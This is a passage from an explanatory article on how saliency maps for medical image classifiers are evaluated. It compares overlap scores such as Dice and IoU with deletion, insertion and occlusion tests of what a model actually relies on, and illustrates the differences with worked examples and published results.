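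Hathalia, Elegbede and Liu (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images*, used whole lungs as the reference. They drew the lung masks themselves, without independent outlines from radiologists, and compared them with maps from variants of layer-wise relevance propagation and a related method. With a threshold at half of the maximum, the best mean IoU was 0.57 for pneumonia. The highest overlap, 0.77, came from COVID-19 patients whose X-rays showed no visible pneumonia to locate. Hathalia and colleagues state that their score measures alignment with the lungs, not whether a map has found a lesion.

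Seven of the 16 methods had the same rounded IoU for these COVID-19 cases, 0.77 at the lower threshold and 0.76 at the higher one. This could mean that all seven highlighted the lungs equally well. They would also get matching scores if their regions covered almost the whole image and the lungs filled about three quarters of it. Reporting the areas of the masks and regions would distinguish these two possibilities.

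We therefore can't tell from an IoU of 0.77 for lungs and a Dice of 0.126 for retinal lesions which classifier has the better explanations. A lesion mask can show whether a map highlights visible disease. A lung mask can help detect maps that highlight the shoulders or the image border, but IoU is a poor score for this. If a pneumonia fills 5% of the lungs, a map that marks it perfectly has an IoU of 0.05 with the lung mask. Mass in mask would give that map a 1 and still penalize saliency outside the lungs.

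### How disagreement limits the score

Annotators who follow the same instruction still draw different outlines. Even in the benchmark by Saporta and colleagues, the highest mean IoU between the two groups of radiologists was 0.720, for enlarged hearts. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues report a mean IoU of 0.37 for consolidation, which corresponds to a mean Dice of at most 0.54. When experts disagree this much, small differences in Dice between saliency methods are hard to interpret. If one method has a Dice of 0.50 with a single radiologist's outlines and another has 0.55, the second may simply be closer to that person's drawing habits.

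Seniority doesn't necessarily reduce disagreement. In *CheXthought*, the median IoU of attended regions was 0.630 for second-year trainees and 0.602 for fully qualified doctors. Discussion may reduce some disagreements more than others. In the study by Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues, the radiologists discussed difficult cases and received written definitions after their first round. Their kappa for the presence of consolidation rose from 0.36 to 0.50, although the rise is uncertain with so few X-rays, while the IoU of their ellipses hardly changed.

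The choice of reference group can also change a conclusion. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) compared boxes from the two groups of radiologists in CheXlocalize across 1,294 image-finding pairs. It tested whether the human benchmark boxes matched the reference better than copies of themselves moved to other positions did. At an IoU threshold of 0.1, they did so on seven of eight findings, but on four when the two groups swapped roles. IoU is the same whichever box is the reference, so the change must come from the moved copies, which take their size from the box being tested.

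### Using several annotations

A researcher who has several outlines of the same finding can combine them or score a saliency map against each one. Suppose three radiologists each mark 80 pixels. All three mark the same 40 pixels, each pair shares another 10 that the third doesn't mark, and each radiologist marks 20 that nobody else does. The saliency map marks the 70 pixels that at least two radiologists marked.

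| Reference | Size in pixels | Dice of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by all three | 40 | 0.73 |
| Marked by at least two | 70 | 1.00 |
| Marked by anyone | 130 | 0.70 |
| One radiologist's outline | 80 | 0.80 |

Any two of the radiologists' outlines share 50 pixels, so their Dice is 0.63. The map has a Dice of 0.80 with each outline. A saliency map can therefore exceed the agreement between experts by marking the area where their outlines tend to overlap, without being better than the experts at recognizing disease.

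Scoring the map against each annotator's outline separately keeps their disagreement visible, especially if the paper also reports the Dice between annotators. Another approach is to require the map to cover every pixel that all annotators marked and stay within the pixels that at least one marked, so that disputed pixels don't affect the result. The example map meets both requirements. Its Dice with the largest region is 0.70 rather than 1 only because it leaves out disputed pixels.

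A researcher can also keep the disagreement in the reference by giving each pixel the share of annotators who marked it. Ayhan and colleagues used a version of Dice that accepts such graded values. If R is the value of a pixel in the map and S its value in the reference, the score is

D = 2ΣRS / (ΣR² + ΣS²)

In the example, S is 1 for 40 pixels, 2/3 for 30 and 1/3 for 60, which gives a Dice of 120/130 = 0.92. This version needs no threshold for the map and no vote among the radiologists, but it treats a saliency score of 0.67 as equivalent to two out of three radiologists marking the pixel, which is justified only if the researcher has calibrated the scores.

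None of these methods corrects for an instruction that all the annotators followed. Averaging ten outlines of an enlarged heart gives a more reliable outline than using one, but the average still leaves out the chest wall because every annotator was told to outline the heart.

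## The argument from overlap to a valid explanation

Suppose a researcher has a carefully drawn mask, a threshold fixed in advance and a Dice coefficient well above every model-free baseline. To conclude from this score that the saliency map is faithful, the researcher would have to reason roughly as follows:

1. The mask marks the relevant evidence.
2. The model relies on that evidence.
3. A faithful map would therefore match the mask.
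4. This map matches the mask.
5. This map is therefore faithful.

Researchers seldom state the full argument, but they rely on parts of it. According to *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, the central assumption behind comparisons with annotated data is that if a model predicts accurately, it presumably uses the intended evidence.

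### Relevant to the diagnosis or to the model

A radiologist marks pixels that are relevant to the diagnosis, while a faithful map highlights pixels that are relevant to the model's output. The argument holds only if these two sets are the same. The radiologist may also leave out some relevant pixels. For example, an outline of an enlarged heart excludes the chest wall, which is also relevant to the diagnosis.

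Agreement with even a perfect mask would not validate an explanation, because the mask is the same for every model. Suppose that, on the same X-ray, one classifier responds to the air around the lung and another responds to a chest tube. Faithful saliency maps for the two must differ, so a single mask can't match both.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (XAI means explainable AI), trace the mistake to a habit from prediction tasks. Human labels are a reasonable ground truth for a prediction, which should match the patient's condition, but an explanation should match the model's decision process. They compare a saliency method to a microscope or an MRI scanner. These instruments are meant to show what is there, so it would make little sense to grade them by how closely their images match what the viewer expected.

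### What accuracy shows about the evidence

A model can make accurate predictions by using a shortcut, so accuracy doesn't establish that it relies on the marked evidence, although accuracy is the usual support for that claim. In an invented test set of 1,000 X-rays, 200 show a pneumothorax. Chest tubes appear in 160 of those 200 and in 20 of the other 800. A classifier that detects only tubes gets 160 + 780 = 940 X-rays right, an accuracy of 94%.

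Dembinsky and colleagues found that some researchers score maps only where the prediction is correct and confident, to keep wrong predictions out of the evaluation. In the invented test set, however, every correctly detected pneumothorax comes with a tube, so this filter would keep exactly the cases in which the shortcut worked.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, showed that a network can reach high accuracy without training. They gave VGG-16, a standard image network, random weights, and it classified 0.102% of ordinary photographs correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. They then altered each photograph, by an amount too small for people to notice, to raise the network's score for the correct class. The untrained network classified 99.956% of the altered photographs correctly, compared with 72.230%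 for a trained network on the originals.

The objects hadn't moved, so an annotator would have drawn the same masks, but the untrained network had never learned to recognize an object. Grad-CAM highlighted the objects for the trained network but not for the untrained one, and the poor overlap for the untrained network may not mean that Grad-CAM explained it incorrectly. The experiment shows that accuracy alone can't establish that a medical classifier uses the lesion. It doesn't show how often accurate classifiers ignore the lesion, because hospital images don't contain alterations made with knowledge of the right answer.

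A researcher who cites high overlap as evidence that a classifier's reasoning is sound is also arguing in a circle, because they have already assumed that the classifier relies on the right evidence.

### Why a faithful map can miss the mask

Even if the model relies on the lesion, a faithful map matches the mask only if the model uses the whole lesion and nothing else. Suppose a round lesion has a radius of 20 pixels, and a classifier recognizes it by a ring 2 pixels wide at its edge. The lesion covers about 1,257 pixels and the ring about 239. A map that marks exactly the ring has a Dice of 2 × 239/(239 + 1,257) = 0.32. A map that fills the whole lesion scores 1, although most of the pixels it marks made no difference to the classifier. In the study by Ayhan and colleagues, the retinal maps that marked only the boundary of large fluid pockets may be a real example of this.

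Whether a map is faithful also depends on what it is supposed to show. Wang and Wang illustrate this with a linear model, whose workings are fully known. One map can show each pixel's weight, which is how strongly the score would respond if the pixel changed. Another can show the weight multiplied by the pixel's value, which is how much the pixel added to the score.

Such a model might have just two pixels. The first lies in a pocket of air and has a brightness of 0 and a weight of −3, so the score rises as the pixel gets darker. The second lies on a rib and has a brightness of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5. A map of weight sizes ranks the air pixel first, with 3 against 0.5, while a map of contributions (weight times brightness) ranks the rib pixel first, with 0.45 against 0. Both maps describe the model exactly. If the mask contains only the air pixel, the top pixel of the first map overlaps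 it perfectly and the top pixel of the second doesn't overlap it at all.

### The reversed conditional

Even if all of this is true and a faithful map would match the mask, a map that matches the mask isn't necessarily faithful. Inferring faithfulness from a match is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Similarly, a collapsed lung usually causes breathlessness, but most breathless patients don't have a collapsed lung.

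A map that only traces edges shows how the inference fails. An edge filter applied to the image with the round lesion may produce the same ring as the faithful map of the classifier that uses the border. The two maps would then have the same Dice, even though the filter makes its map without a classifier. Wang and Wang note that an edge detector could do well in the pointing game in the same way.

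Dice is calculated from a map and a mask, without reference to the model. If we kept both regions fixed but replaced the classifier with one that relies on chest tubes, the score would stay the same even though a map that had been faithful to the original classifier would no longer be faithful.

Jin and colleagues express this with a causal diagram. The model and the saliency method produce the map. Comparing the map with a human mask gives its plausibility, and comparing it with the model gives its faithfulness. Once the map is fixed, the two scores are independent, and Jin and colleagues conclude that plausibility can't indicate faithfulness.

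That conclusion is too strong. Two effects of a common cause can be independent once the cause is fixed and still predict each other when it varies. At a given air pressure, a barometer's reading is unrelated to whether a storm comes, but barometers still help forecast storms because air pressure varies. Likewise, high overlap could be evidence of faithfulness across many maps. The strength of that evidence depends on how often unfaithful maps also have high overlap.

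### Four combinations of map and model

The table applies this to pneumothorax.

| | Classifier relies on the air | Classifier relies on a chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful map | High overlap if it uses the whole pocket, lower if it uses part | Overlap near zero |
| Unfaithful map | Any overlap | Any overlap |

Suppose the air is a band of 3 × 100 pixels and the tube is 8 pixels wide and 120 long, crossing the band at a right angle. They share 24 pixels. For the classifier that uses the tube, a faithful map that marks the tube has a Dice of 2 × 24/(960 + 300) = 0.04, while an unfaithful map could mark the air and score 1. A developer who tried both saliency methods and kept the one with the higher Dice would discard the map that revealed the shortcut.

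Wang and Wang set out the same four cases. When the map is unfaithful, they expect a low score if the model is sound and an uncertain score if it is unsound. But their own remark about edge detectors suggests that the score is uncertain whether or not the model is sound.

They also built an extreme example of a faithful map with no overlap. A linear classifier of handwritten digits had an accuracy of 79.51%, and the pixel that contributed most to its score always lay inside a box around the digit, which gave a pointing game score of 100%. They then changed the weight of the top left pixel so that it contributed most to the score of every class. All ten scores rose by the same amount, so the accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the pointing game score fell to 0%. Because the model is linear, the maps from before and after the change both show the exact contributions.

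The example is less damaging than a real shortcut would be, because the corner pixel never affects which digit the model chooses. A map explaining why the model chose a 7 over a 1 could reasonably leave that pixel out. The pointing game also exaggerates the change, since one stray pixel would hardly alter the Dice score of a region with hundreds of pixels.

Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate the four combinations with a pair of heatmaps. In their view, a person who judges a map by its appearance reaches the right conclusion only when the model and the map are both correct. This is slightly too harsh, because a doctor who sees a highlighted chest tube and discards the prediction has drawn the right conclusion from an odd-looking map.

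### How much evidence a high overlap provides

Bayes' theorem measures how strongly a high overlap supports the claim that the map is faithful. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a high overlap if the map is faithful, divided by its probability if the map is unrelated to the model. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that a map is faithful, and that 70% of faithful maps have a high overlap. If 10% of unrelated maps also have one, then observing a high overlap multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.10 = 7, and the probability that the map is faithful becomes 7/8 = 0.875. If 50% of unrelated maps have one, the odds are multiplied by only 1.4, and the probability becomes 1.4/2.4 = 0.583.

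| High overlap among unrelated maps | Probability of faithfulness after high overlap | After low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.875 | 0.250 |
| 50% | 0.583 | 0.375 |

The rate of high overlap among unrelated maps therefore matters as much as the score itself. This rate will be high when lesions are large or usually lie in the same place, or when a saliency method follows anatomical outlines, as XRAI may have done when it failed the weight-randomization test.

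Shortcuts also weaken the evidence, because they make high overlap less common among faithful maps. Suppose half of all classifiers for this task rely on chest tubes, and a faithful map of such a classifier has high overlap with the air in only 2% of cases. The rate of high overlap among faithful maps then falls from 70% to 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 36%. If unrelated maps have high overlap in 50% of cases, the likelihood ratio is 0.72, so high overlap lowers the probability that a map is faithful from 0.50 to 0.42.

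Trying several methods and reporting the best has a similar effect. If eight unrelated methods each have an independent 10% chance of a high overlap, the chance that at least one has a high overlap is 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%.

More images don't necessarily help either. Three independent results with a ratio of 1.4 would raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.73. But results from one saliency method are not independent, because a method that traces lung borders does so on every X-ray. A thousand images may give a precise estimate of the method's mean Dice but barely change the probability that its maps are faithful.

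### A reliable measure can be an invalid one

Test theory, the study of how well tests measure what they are supposed to, has long distinguished reliability from validity. A measure is reliable if repeating it gives consistent results, and valid for a particular purpose if it measures what the user wants to know. A tape measure gives nearly the same head circumference every time, but that doesn't make head circumference a valid measure of intelligence.

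Dice can be highly reliable. Laboratories that use the same map, mask and threshold will all calculate the same score. Clear instructions and several annotators reduce variation in the masks. These improvements make Dice a better measure of localization, but they do not affect whether it is a valid measure of faithfulness.

Low reliability limits validity. In classical test theory, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences instead of measurement error. A measure with a reliability of 0.64 can't have a correlation above √0.64 = 0.8 with anything else. But even a perfectly reliable measure can be unrelated to the quantity of interest.

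Overlap has face validity, meaning that it looks like a sensible test. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, use the term for individual examples that look convincing, and found that one in three papers introducing an explanation method offered no other evidence. A Dice score covers a whole test set, but it still compares the saliency map with what a person expected.

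Criterion validity is a stronger requirement because the measure has to agree with an accepted standard, which for faithfulness means models whose evidence is known. This is why Dembinsky and colleagues split comparisons with reference data into two groups. They count comparisons with human annotations as tests of plausibility, and they count a comparison as a test of faithfulness, which they call fidelity, only when the researchers constructed the data so that exactly one explanation of the label is correct. Both kinds of test may use IoU. Of the 119 publications they list for such comparisons, 69 used human annotations and 50 used synthetic data. They note that some of the synthetic datasets allow more than one valid explanation, so using synthetic data does not guarantee a test of faithfulness.

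Overlap also depends on the model, not just the saliency method. Jin and colleagues compared 12 saliency methods on classifiers for brain tumours and for knee injuries, scoring each method by the share of salient features inside the lesion mask. The methods' average scores on the two tasks were only moderately correlated, and scores were significantly higher for the brain, where the classifiers were also more accurate (89% against 70%). Faithfulness might vary between tasks too, so this doesn't prove that the score is invalid, but scoring best on one benchmark is not enough to recommend a method for general use.

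### The dispute over plausibility

Researchers often judge explanations by their plausibility, meaning how well they match human expectations. Jin and colleagues, drawing on the review by Nauta and colleagues, report that 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation used plausibility, more than used any other criterion. The critics agree that plausibility and faithfulness are different, but they disagree about what role plausibility should have.

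Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should use no human-provided labels, because an explanation method must work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. For example, when a classifier reports a pneumothorax on the X-ray of a healthy patient, the mask is empty, so every map that marks anything has a Dice of 0. Yet this is when a doctor most needs to know what the classifier responded to.

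They also regard perfect faithfulness as practically unattainable, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular task or kind of input. Under this more realistic but more specific standard, a researcher relying on overlap would have to show that maps with higher overlap are more faithful on the images in question.

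In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. People who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision, but a system built to be plausible is designed to persuade them. They imagine a program that selects words from a film review, having learned from human highlights which words people consider good reasons, and then classifies the review from those words alone. It wrongly judges a review to be negative because the film is about Iran, but it selects the word "disappointed". The highlight matches what a person would have marked and hides the real reason.

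Wang and Wang call this kind of problem the pitfall of plausibility. They advise against using plausibility as the only measure and point out that implausible maps are often the useful ones, since they can reveal a fault in the model. But they go too far in arguing that we should attribute a mismatch between map and human knowledge to the model and not to the explanation. A coarse or badly designed saliency method can miss the lesion even when the model relied on it.

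Jin and colleagues take the most sweeping position, recommending against using plausibility to evaluate or optimize explanation methods at all. They are concerned about how plausible maps affect the people who see them. They reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion and heatmap. The doctors rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement. The mean rating was 6.45 for the 649 decisions that agreed with the AI and 3.82 for the 95 that did not.

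The difference remained when they controlled for how easy each scan was. Part of it may still have arisen because doctors who already agreed with the AI judged its map more favorably. *Sensible AI* (2022), which applies research on how people make sense of events, gives a reason to expect that the map had at least some real influence. It argues that people tend to stop at a plausible explanation instead of searching for the accurate one. Its example is a radiologist who might not examine a saliency map closely enough to notice that the model relies on a spurious correlation.

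Jin and colleagues also prove that such influence can't make doctor and AI together better than the better of the two if plausibility is unrelated to whether the AI is right. In the simplest version, the doctor accepts a share a of the AI's suggestions, whether they are right or wrong, and otherwise relies on independent judgement. If the AI's accuracy is A and the doctor's is H, their joint accuracy is

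aA + (1 − a)H

This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the larger of A and H. If the AI is 85% accurate, the doctor is 80% accurate and the doctor accepts 60% of suggestions, joint accuracy is 83%. Suppose instead that maps look more plausible when the AI is right, so the doctor accepts 90% of correct suggestions and 30% of wrong ones. Joint accuracy rises to 0.85 × 0.90 + (0.085 + 0.105) × 0.80 = 91.7%, where the sum in brackets is the share of suggestions the doctor rejects. Earlier work by the same group found no significant difference in plausibility between correct and incorrect predictions on two medical imaging tasks.

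Their other main finding is weaker than it sounds. Among 16 saliency methods for the brain tumour classifiers, those with higher average plausibility also produced more "misleading explanations", meaning plausible maps for wrong predictions. But the classifiers' mistakes were the same for every method, so a method that raises overlap on all images will almost automatically raise it on the misclassified ones. A misleading explanation in this sense can also be faithful. A classifier can base its prediction on the tumour and still get the grade wrong, and a faithful map would then highlight the tumour. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the 16 methods differed in faithfulness, and that it is unknown whether the pattern would hold among highly faithful ones.

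Dembinsky and colleagues take a more moderate view, keeping plausibility as one of seven separate criteria for a good explanation but calling fidelity the most critical for trust. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) likewise says explanations should ideally be both faithful and plausible, but warns that a plausible but unfaithful one may deceive its users. Separate scores seem better than a ban, because a faithful map that no doctor can interpret is of little use in a clinic.

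### What overlap is still good for

Jin, Li and Hamarneh note in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* that heatmaps are the most common form of explanation for medical images. Doctors often need to find the lesion, and a heatmap that leads a radiologist to a small pneumothorax can help the patient even if it misrepresents how the classifier made its prediction. Dice or a hit rate is a reasonable test of that use. But if finding the lesion is the whole purpose, the software should label the highlighted region as a suggested location, not as the reason for the prediction.

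Helping users doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because sensible highlights would signal a correct answer, even though they would have nothing to do with how the system reached that answer. An X-ray program could similarly draw a blob on the lung when its confidence was high and in the margin when it was low.

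Low overlap is also useful as a warning sign. If a map repeatedly falls outside the lesion, the model, the saliency method or the mask needs checking, and the check may uncover a shortcut. Jin and colleagues accept this use of plausibility as a means to an end, and suggest measuring how well it tracks whatever the user wants to detect. The results so far are modest. For 16 saliency methods on brain tumour scans, the correlation between plausibility and the quality of the model's decision was around 0.3 to 0.4. They also cite a test of whether maps could reveal a known confounder in chest X-rays, in which only two of six methods scored highly. Given these results, low overlap can help to select cases for review, but high overlap is not good evidence that nothing is wrong.

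The case for overlap is strongest when other evidence, such as a deletion test, has already shown that the map is faithful. Comparing the map with the human-marked region then tests the model instead of the map. If the map lies mostly outside the lesion, we can conclude that the model relies on something else, without assuming that the model was sound.

Mass in mask suits such an audit better than Dice, because a sound model may need only part of the lesion. The faithful map of the lesion's border has a Dice of just 0.32, but all of its saliency lies inside the mask, so its mass in mask is 1. The faithful map of the chest tube has a mass in mask of 24/960 = 0.025 if its saliency is even. An auditor who used Dice with a cutoff of 0.5 would reject both classifiers, but one who used mass in mask would accept the classifier that uses the border, at least on location. Mass in mask can't show whether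 a classifier that uses only a tumour has learned to grade it correctly.

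## Testing what the model relies on

To find out what a classifier relies on, a researcher has to change the image and watch the output.

### Deletion, insertion and occlusion

A deletion test removes pixels in the order in which the saliency map ranks them:

1. Give the classifier the intact X-ray and record its output for pneumothorax.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 5%, with a filler such as black or grey.
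3. Run the classifier again and record the new output.
4. Repeat with the next 5% until nothing of the X-ray remains.
5. Plot the output against the share replaced and measure the area under the curve.

If the classifier relies on the highest-ranked pixels, its output falls early and the area is small. In the invented results below, two maps rank the pixels of the same X-ray differently.

| Share replaced | Output, following map A | Output, following map B |
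|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Area under the curve | 0.26 | 0.52 |

Map A does better, and no one needed a mask to find that out, so the test also works on false alarms.

An insertion test instead starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area under the output curve is better. The insertion and deletion tests can disagree. If an X-ray shows two lesions and either is enough for the classifier, a map that marks only one does well on insertion but badly on deletion, because the other lesion keeps the output high after the marked one is deleted.

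Patch occlusion doesn't require a saliency map. The researcher covers one square of the image at a time and maps how much the model's output changes, and can then compare this occlusion map with a saliency map. Redundancy is a problem here too. If an image has two lesions and either is enough for the model's prediction, covering only one barely changes the output, so both look unimportant.

All three tests share a weakness. An X-ray with a grey hole in it is unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in the model's output may come from the missing evidence or from the hole itself. A common safeguard is to delete the same number of pixels at random and compare the results.

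### Overlap and reliance on the same polyp images

Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco measured both overlap and reliance for their 1,000 colonoscopy images. They replaced the pixels in the top 20% of each map with a uniform average colour and recorded the drop in the classifier's raw score for "polyp", before its conversion to a probability. They also report results for the 172 images on which the classifier was most confident. XGrad-CAM in the table is another Grad-CAM variant, with a different weighting.

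| Map | IoU, all images | Score drop, all images | IoU, confident images | Score drop, confident images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 0.269 | −0.192 | 0.452 | 1.687 |
| HiResCAM | 0.219 | 0.321 | 0.350 | 1.657 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.134 | −0.600 | 0.202 | 0.518 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.130 | −0.370 | 0.169 | 0.672 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.126 | −0.359 | 0.219 | 0.798 |
| Random deletion | – | 0.562 | – | 1.906 |

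Across all images, Eigen-CAM had the best overlap, yet deleting the area it highlighted raised the polyp score on average. Eigen-CAM doesn't use the class score, so it can highlight a conspicuous polyp that dominates the network's last feature maps, whether or not the polyp affects the prediction.

On the confident images, Eigen-CAM and HiResCAM led on both measures, and the two rankings of the five methods differed only in the order of the last two. So overlap and deletion response can agree closely when the classifier has clearly detected something. The two columns for all images imply that the mean drop on the other 828 images was about −0.58 for Eigen-CAM and 0.04 for HiResCAM.

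The classifier itself probably explains part of this. Of the 721 positive images in its training set, 702 showed polyps that doctors had lifted with injected dye before removing them, and only 19 showed ordinary polyps. All 1,000 audit images showed ordinary polyps. In a separate test, all 18 false alarms came from images of dyed tissue left after a removal, which suggests that the classifier had partly learned to detect dye. It may not have recognized the polyp at all in many of the audit images, in which case deleting the polyp would have removed no support for its prediction.

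It is harder to dismiss the random deletions, which lowered the score more than any of the five methods did over all the images. On the confident images, their lead over Eigen-CAM and HiResCAM was within the margin of error, but a map meant to find the important pixels should do better than chance. The shape of the deleted area may explain the result. The top 20% of a coarse heatmap forms one or two solid patches, whereas random pixels are scattered over the frame and would disturb the texture everywhere, including on the polyp. A fairer control would move a patch of the same shape to a random place. Without such a control, a positive drop doesn't show that a map found the right pixels, as Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco also conclude.

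### Attention maps in models that answer questions

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and reply in words. Developers often present a model's attention weights, which govern how much it draws on each patch of the image, as a heatmap that explains the answer. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested such heatmaps on chest X-rays with three versions of MedGemma-4B, a medical model, and with models from other families.

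The first test compared the most attended patches with radiologists' boxes on 637 X-rays. The coverage score for the original MedGemma was 0.037 for the true boxes, 0.042 for boxes shifted elsewhere, 0.052 for distant random boxes and 0.048 for boxes of random size. The true boxes scored lowest, so the attention had no special relation to the finding.

For the occlusion test, they divided each X-ray into a 16 × 16 grid, covered each patch in turn with grey, and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell. They calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the attention weights. The table also gives the share of the attention, and of the occlusion effect, that lay inside the radiologists' box.

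| Model | Attention inside the box | Occlusion effect inside the box | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | 0.087 | 0.148 | −0.098 |
| MedGemma, fine-tuned in all layers | 0.091 | 0.180 | −0.168 |
| Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model | 0.198 | 0.031 | −0.117 |
| LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model | 0.066 | 0.005 | 0.137 |

Qwen3-VL had by far the most attention inside the box, but the box mattered much less to its answers than to MedGemma's. Ranking the models by overlap would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about which one relied more on the lesion. The comparison is rough because Qwen3-VL's grid had only 8 × 8 patches.

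LLaVA-RAD is the only model whose attention correlated positively with the effect of occlusion, but the correlation was weak and the effect was close to zero. The model hardly used the X-rays, giving the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time.

The negative correlations are small, and on a second collection of X-rays the correlations for MedGemma were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. These models' attention carries little information about which patches affect the answer, but the results are too weak to show that the models attend to the wrong places.

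As a control, Sadanandan and Behzadan ran Grad-CAM on two ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays and compared the maps with the CheXlocalize outlines. Both classifiers matched the true outlines significantly better than shuffled ones, so the localization test can detect a map that finds the disease. However, the peak of one classifier's map fell inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, below the 42.9% hit rate of MedGemma's attention after fine-tuning, which had raised it from 7.2%. The study also didn't run the patch-occlusion comparison on the classifiers, so it doesn't establish that their maps are faithful.

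Another test needs a mask but no heatmap. Sadanandan and Behzadan used it on CheXagent, a specialist chest X-ray model that doesn't expose its attention. They compared the effect of covering the radiologist's box with the effect of covering a random region of the same size. On one collection the difference was 0.038, too small to distinguish from zero. On another it was 0.568 with a grey filler and 0.692 with blurring. This tests directly whether the model relies on the marked region, so a developer who only wants to check for a shortcut may not need a saliency map.

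### When the two kinds of score agree

Tests of overlap and tests of reliance can also favour the same methods. In *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography*, Brocki, Marchadour and colleagues (2022) chose a task that they expected a network and a doctor to solve in the same way. Their classifier predicted whether a patient had received a contrast agent, which brightens the blood vessels and the heart, before a chest CT scan. It was right on 99.4% of test slices. On 290 slices, a clinical expert helped to mark the areas that doctors look at.

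To measure what the model relies on, they replaced pixels in order of importance, once starting with the most important and once with the least, and plotted the classifier's accuracy each time. Their fidelity score is the area between the two curves, so a map has to identify both the important and the unimportant pixels to score well. For Dice, they averaged each map over segments of the image, kept the highest-ranked segments and reported the best mean Dice at any cutoff. They also calculated the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the map ranks the marked pixels above the others.

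| Method | Fidelity | ROC area | Best mean Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, squared | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white baselines | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Expected gradients | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Plain gradients | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Deconvolution | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
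| Random map | 0.00 | – | 0.09 |

All seven methods beat the random map on fidelity and Dice, and both versions of SmoothGrad did well throughout. The rank correlation is about 0.68 between fidelity and ROC area but only 0.13 between fidelity and Dice, mainly because integrated gradients with a black baseline came second on Dice and last on fidelity. Leaving that method out raises the correlation with Dice to 0.58. These correlations are rough because there are so few methods, but they suggest that overlap gives some information about what the network relies on when the doctor and the network probably use the same evidence.

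Dice can miss improvements in fidelity. Adding a white baseline to integrated gradients, so that dark pixels count, raised fidelity from 0.42 to 0.57 but barely changed Dice.

The fidelity score also has a problem. To erase the evidence for the right answer, Brocki and colleagues filled pixels with black on scans with contrast agent and with white on scans without it. Because contrast agent looks white on a CT scan, the white filler may have added evidence for the wrong answer. A map could then score well by highlighting the places where the model is most likely to mistake filler for a vessel containing contrast agent.

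### The choice of filler

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen tested how much the filler matters. They classified breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or lesion-free using a transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and uses attention to combine them. This let them delete patches without filler through attention masking, which leaves the deleted patches out of the network's calculations. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout follows attention through the layers and weights it by gradients.

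| Order of deletion | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |

Gradient attention rollout ranks first with black filler, Grad-CAM ranks first with two other fillers, and the two tie with attention masking. The differences are tiny and well within the margins of error for 116 test scans, so they mostly show that the two methods are about equally good.

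The gap between the methods and random deletion matters more. HiResCAM was slightly worse than random deletion when the deleted patches were filled with black, but clearly better with attention masking. A researcher who used only black would have dismissed it. The black value was far below any value in the scans, so even a few black patches in arbitrary places probably disrupted the network, and the order of deletion made little difference.

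Attention masking is the cleanest of the four methods, but it has no equivalent in a convolutional classifier, because the filters run over every pixel. Researchers can instead replace the top-ranked pixels in all the training images with filler, retrain the network and measure how much accuracy it loses. The retrained network has been trained on images with filler, but it is no longer the network that the map was supposed to explain.

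Reliance tests are therefore not a gold standard. A careful researcher would use several fillers and a matched random control, and trust only the differences that hold for every filler and against the control.

### Dice against the model's own output

Dice can test faithfulness if the reference comes from the model. Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean (2024), in *MiSuRe Is All You Need to Explain Your Image Segmentation*, used it this way to find out which pixels a segmentation network needs. For the liver on a CT slice, their method works as follows:

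1. Run the network on the whole slice and save its outline of the liver.
2. Black out everything outside that outline and run the network again.
3. Calculate Dice between the new outline and the saved one. If it is 0.9 or less, widen the retained area and try again.
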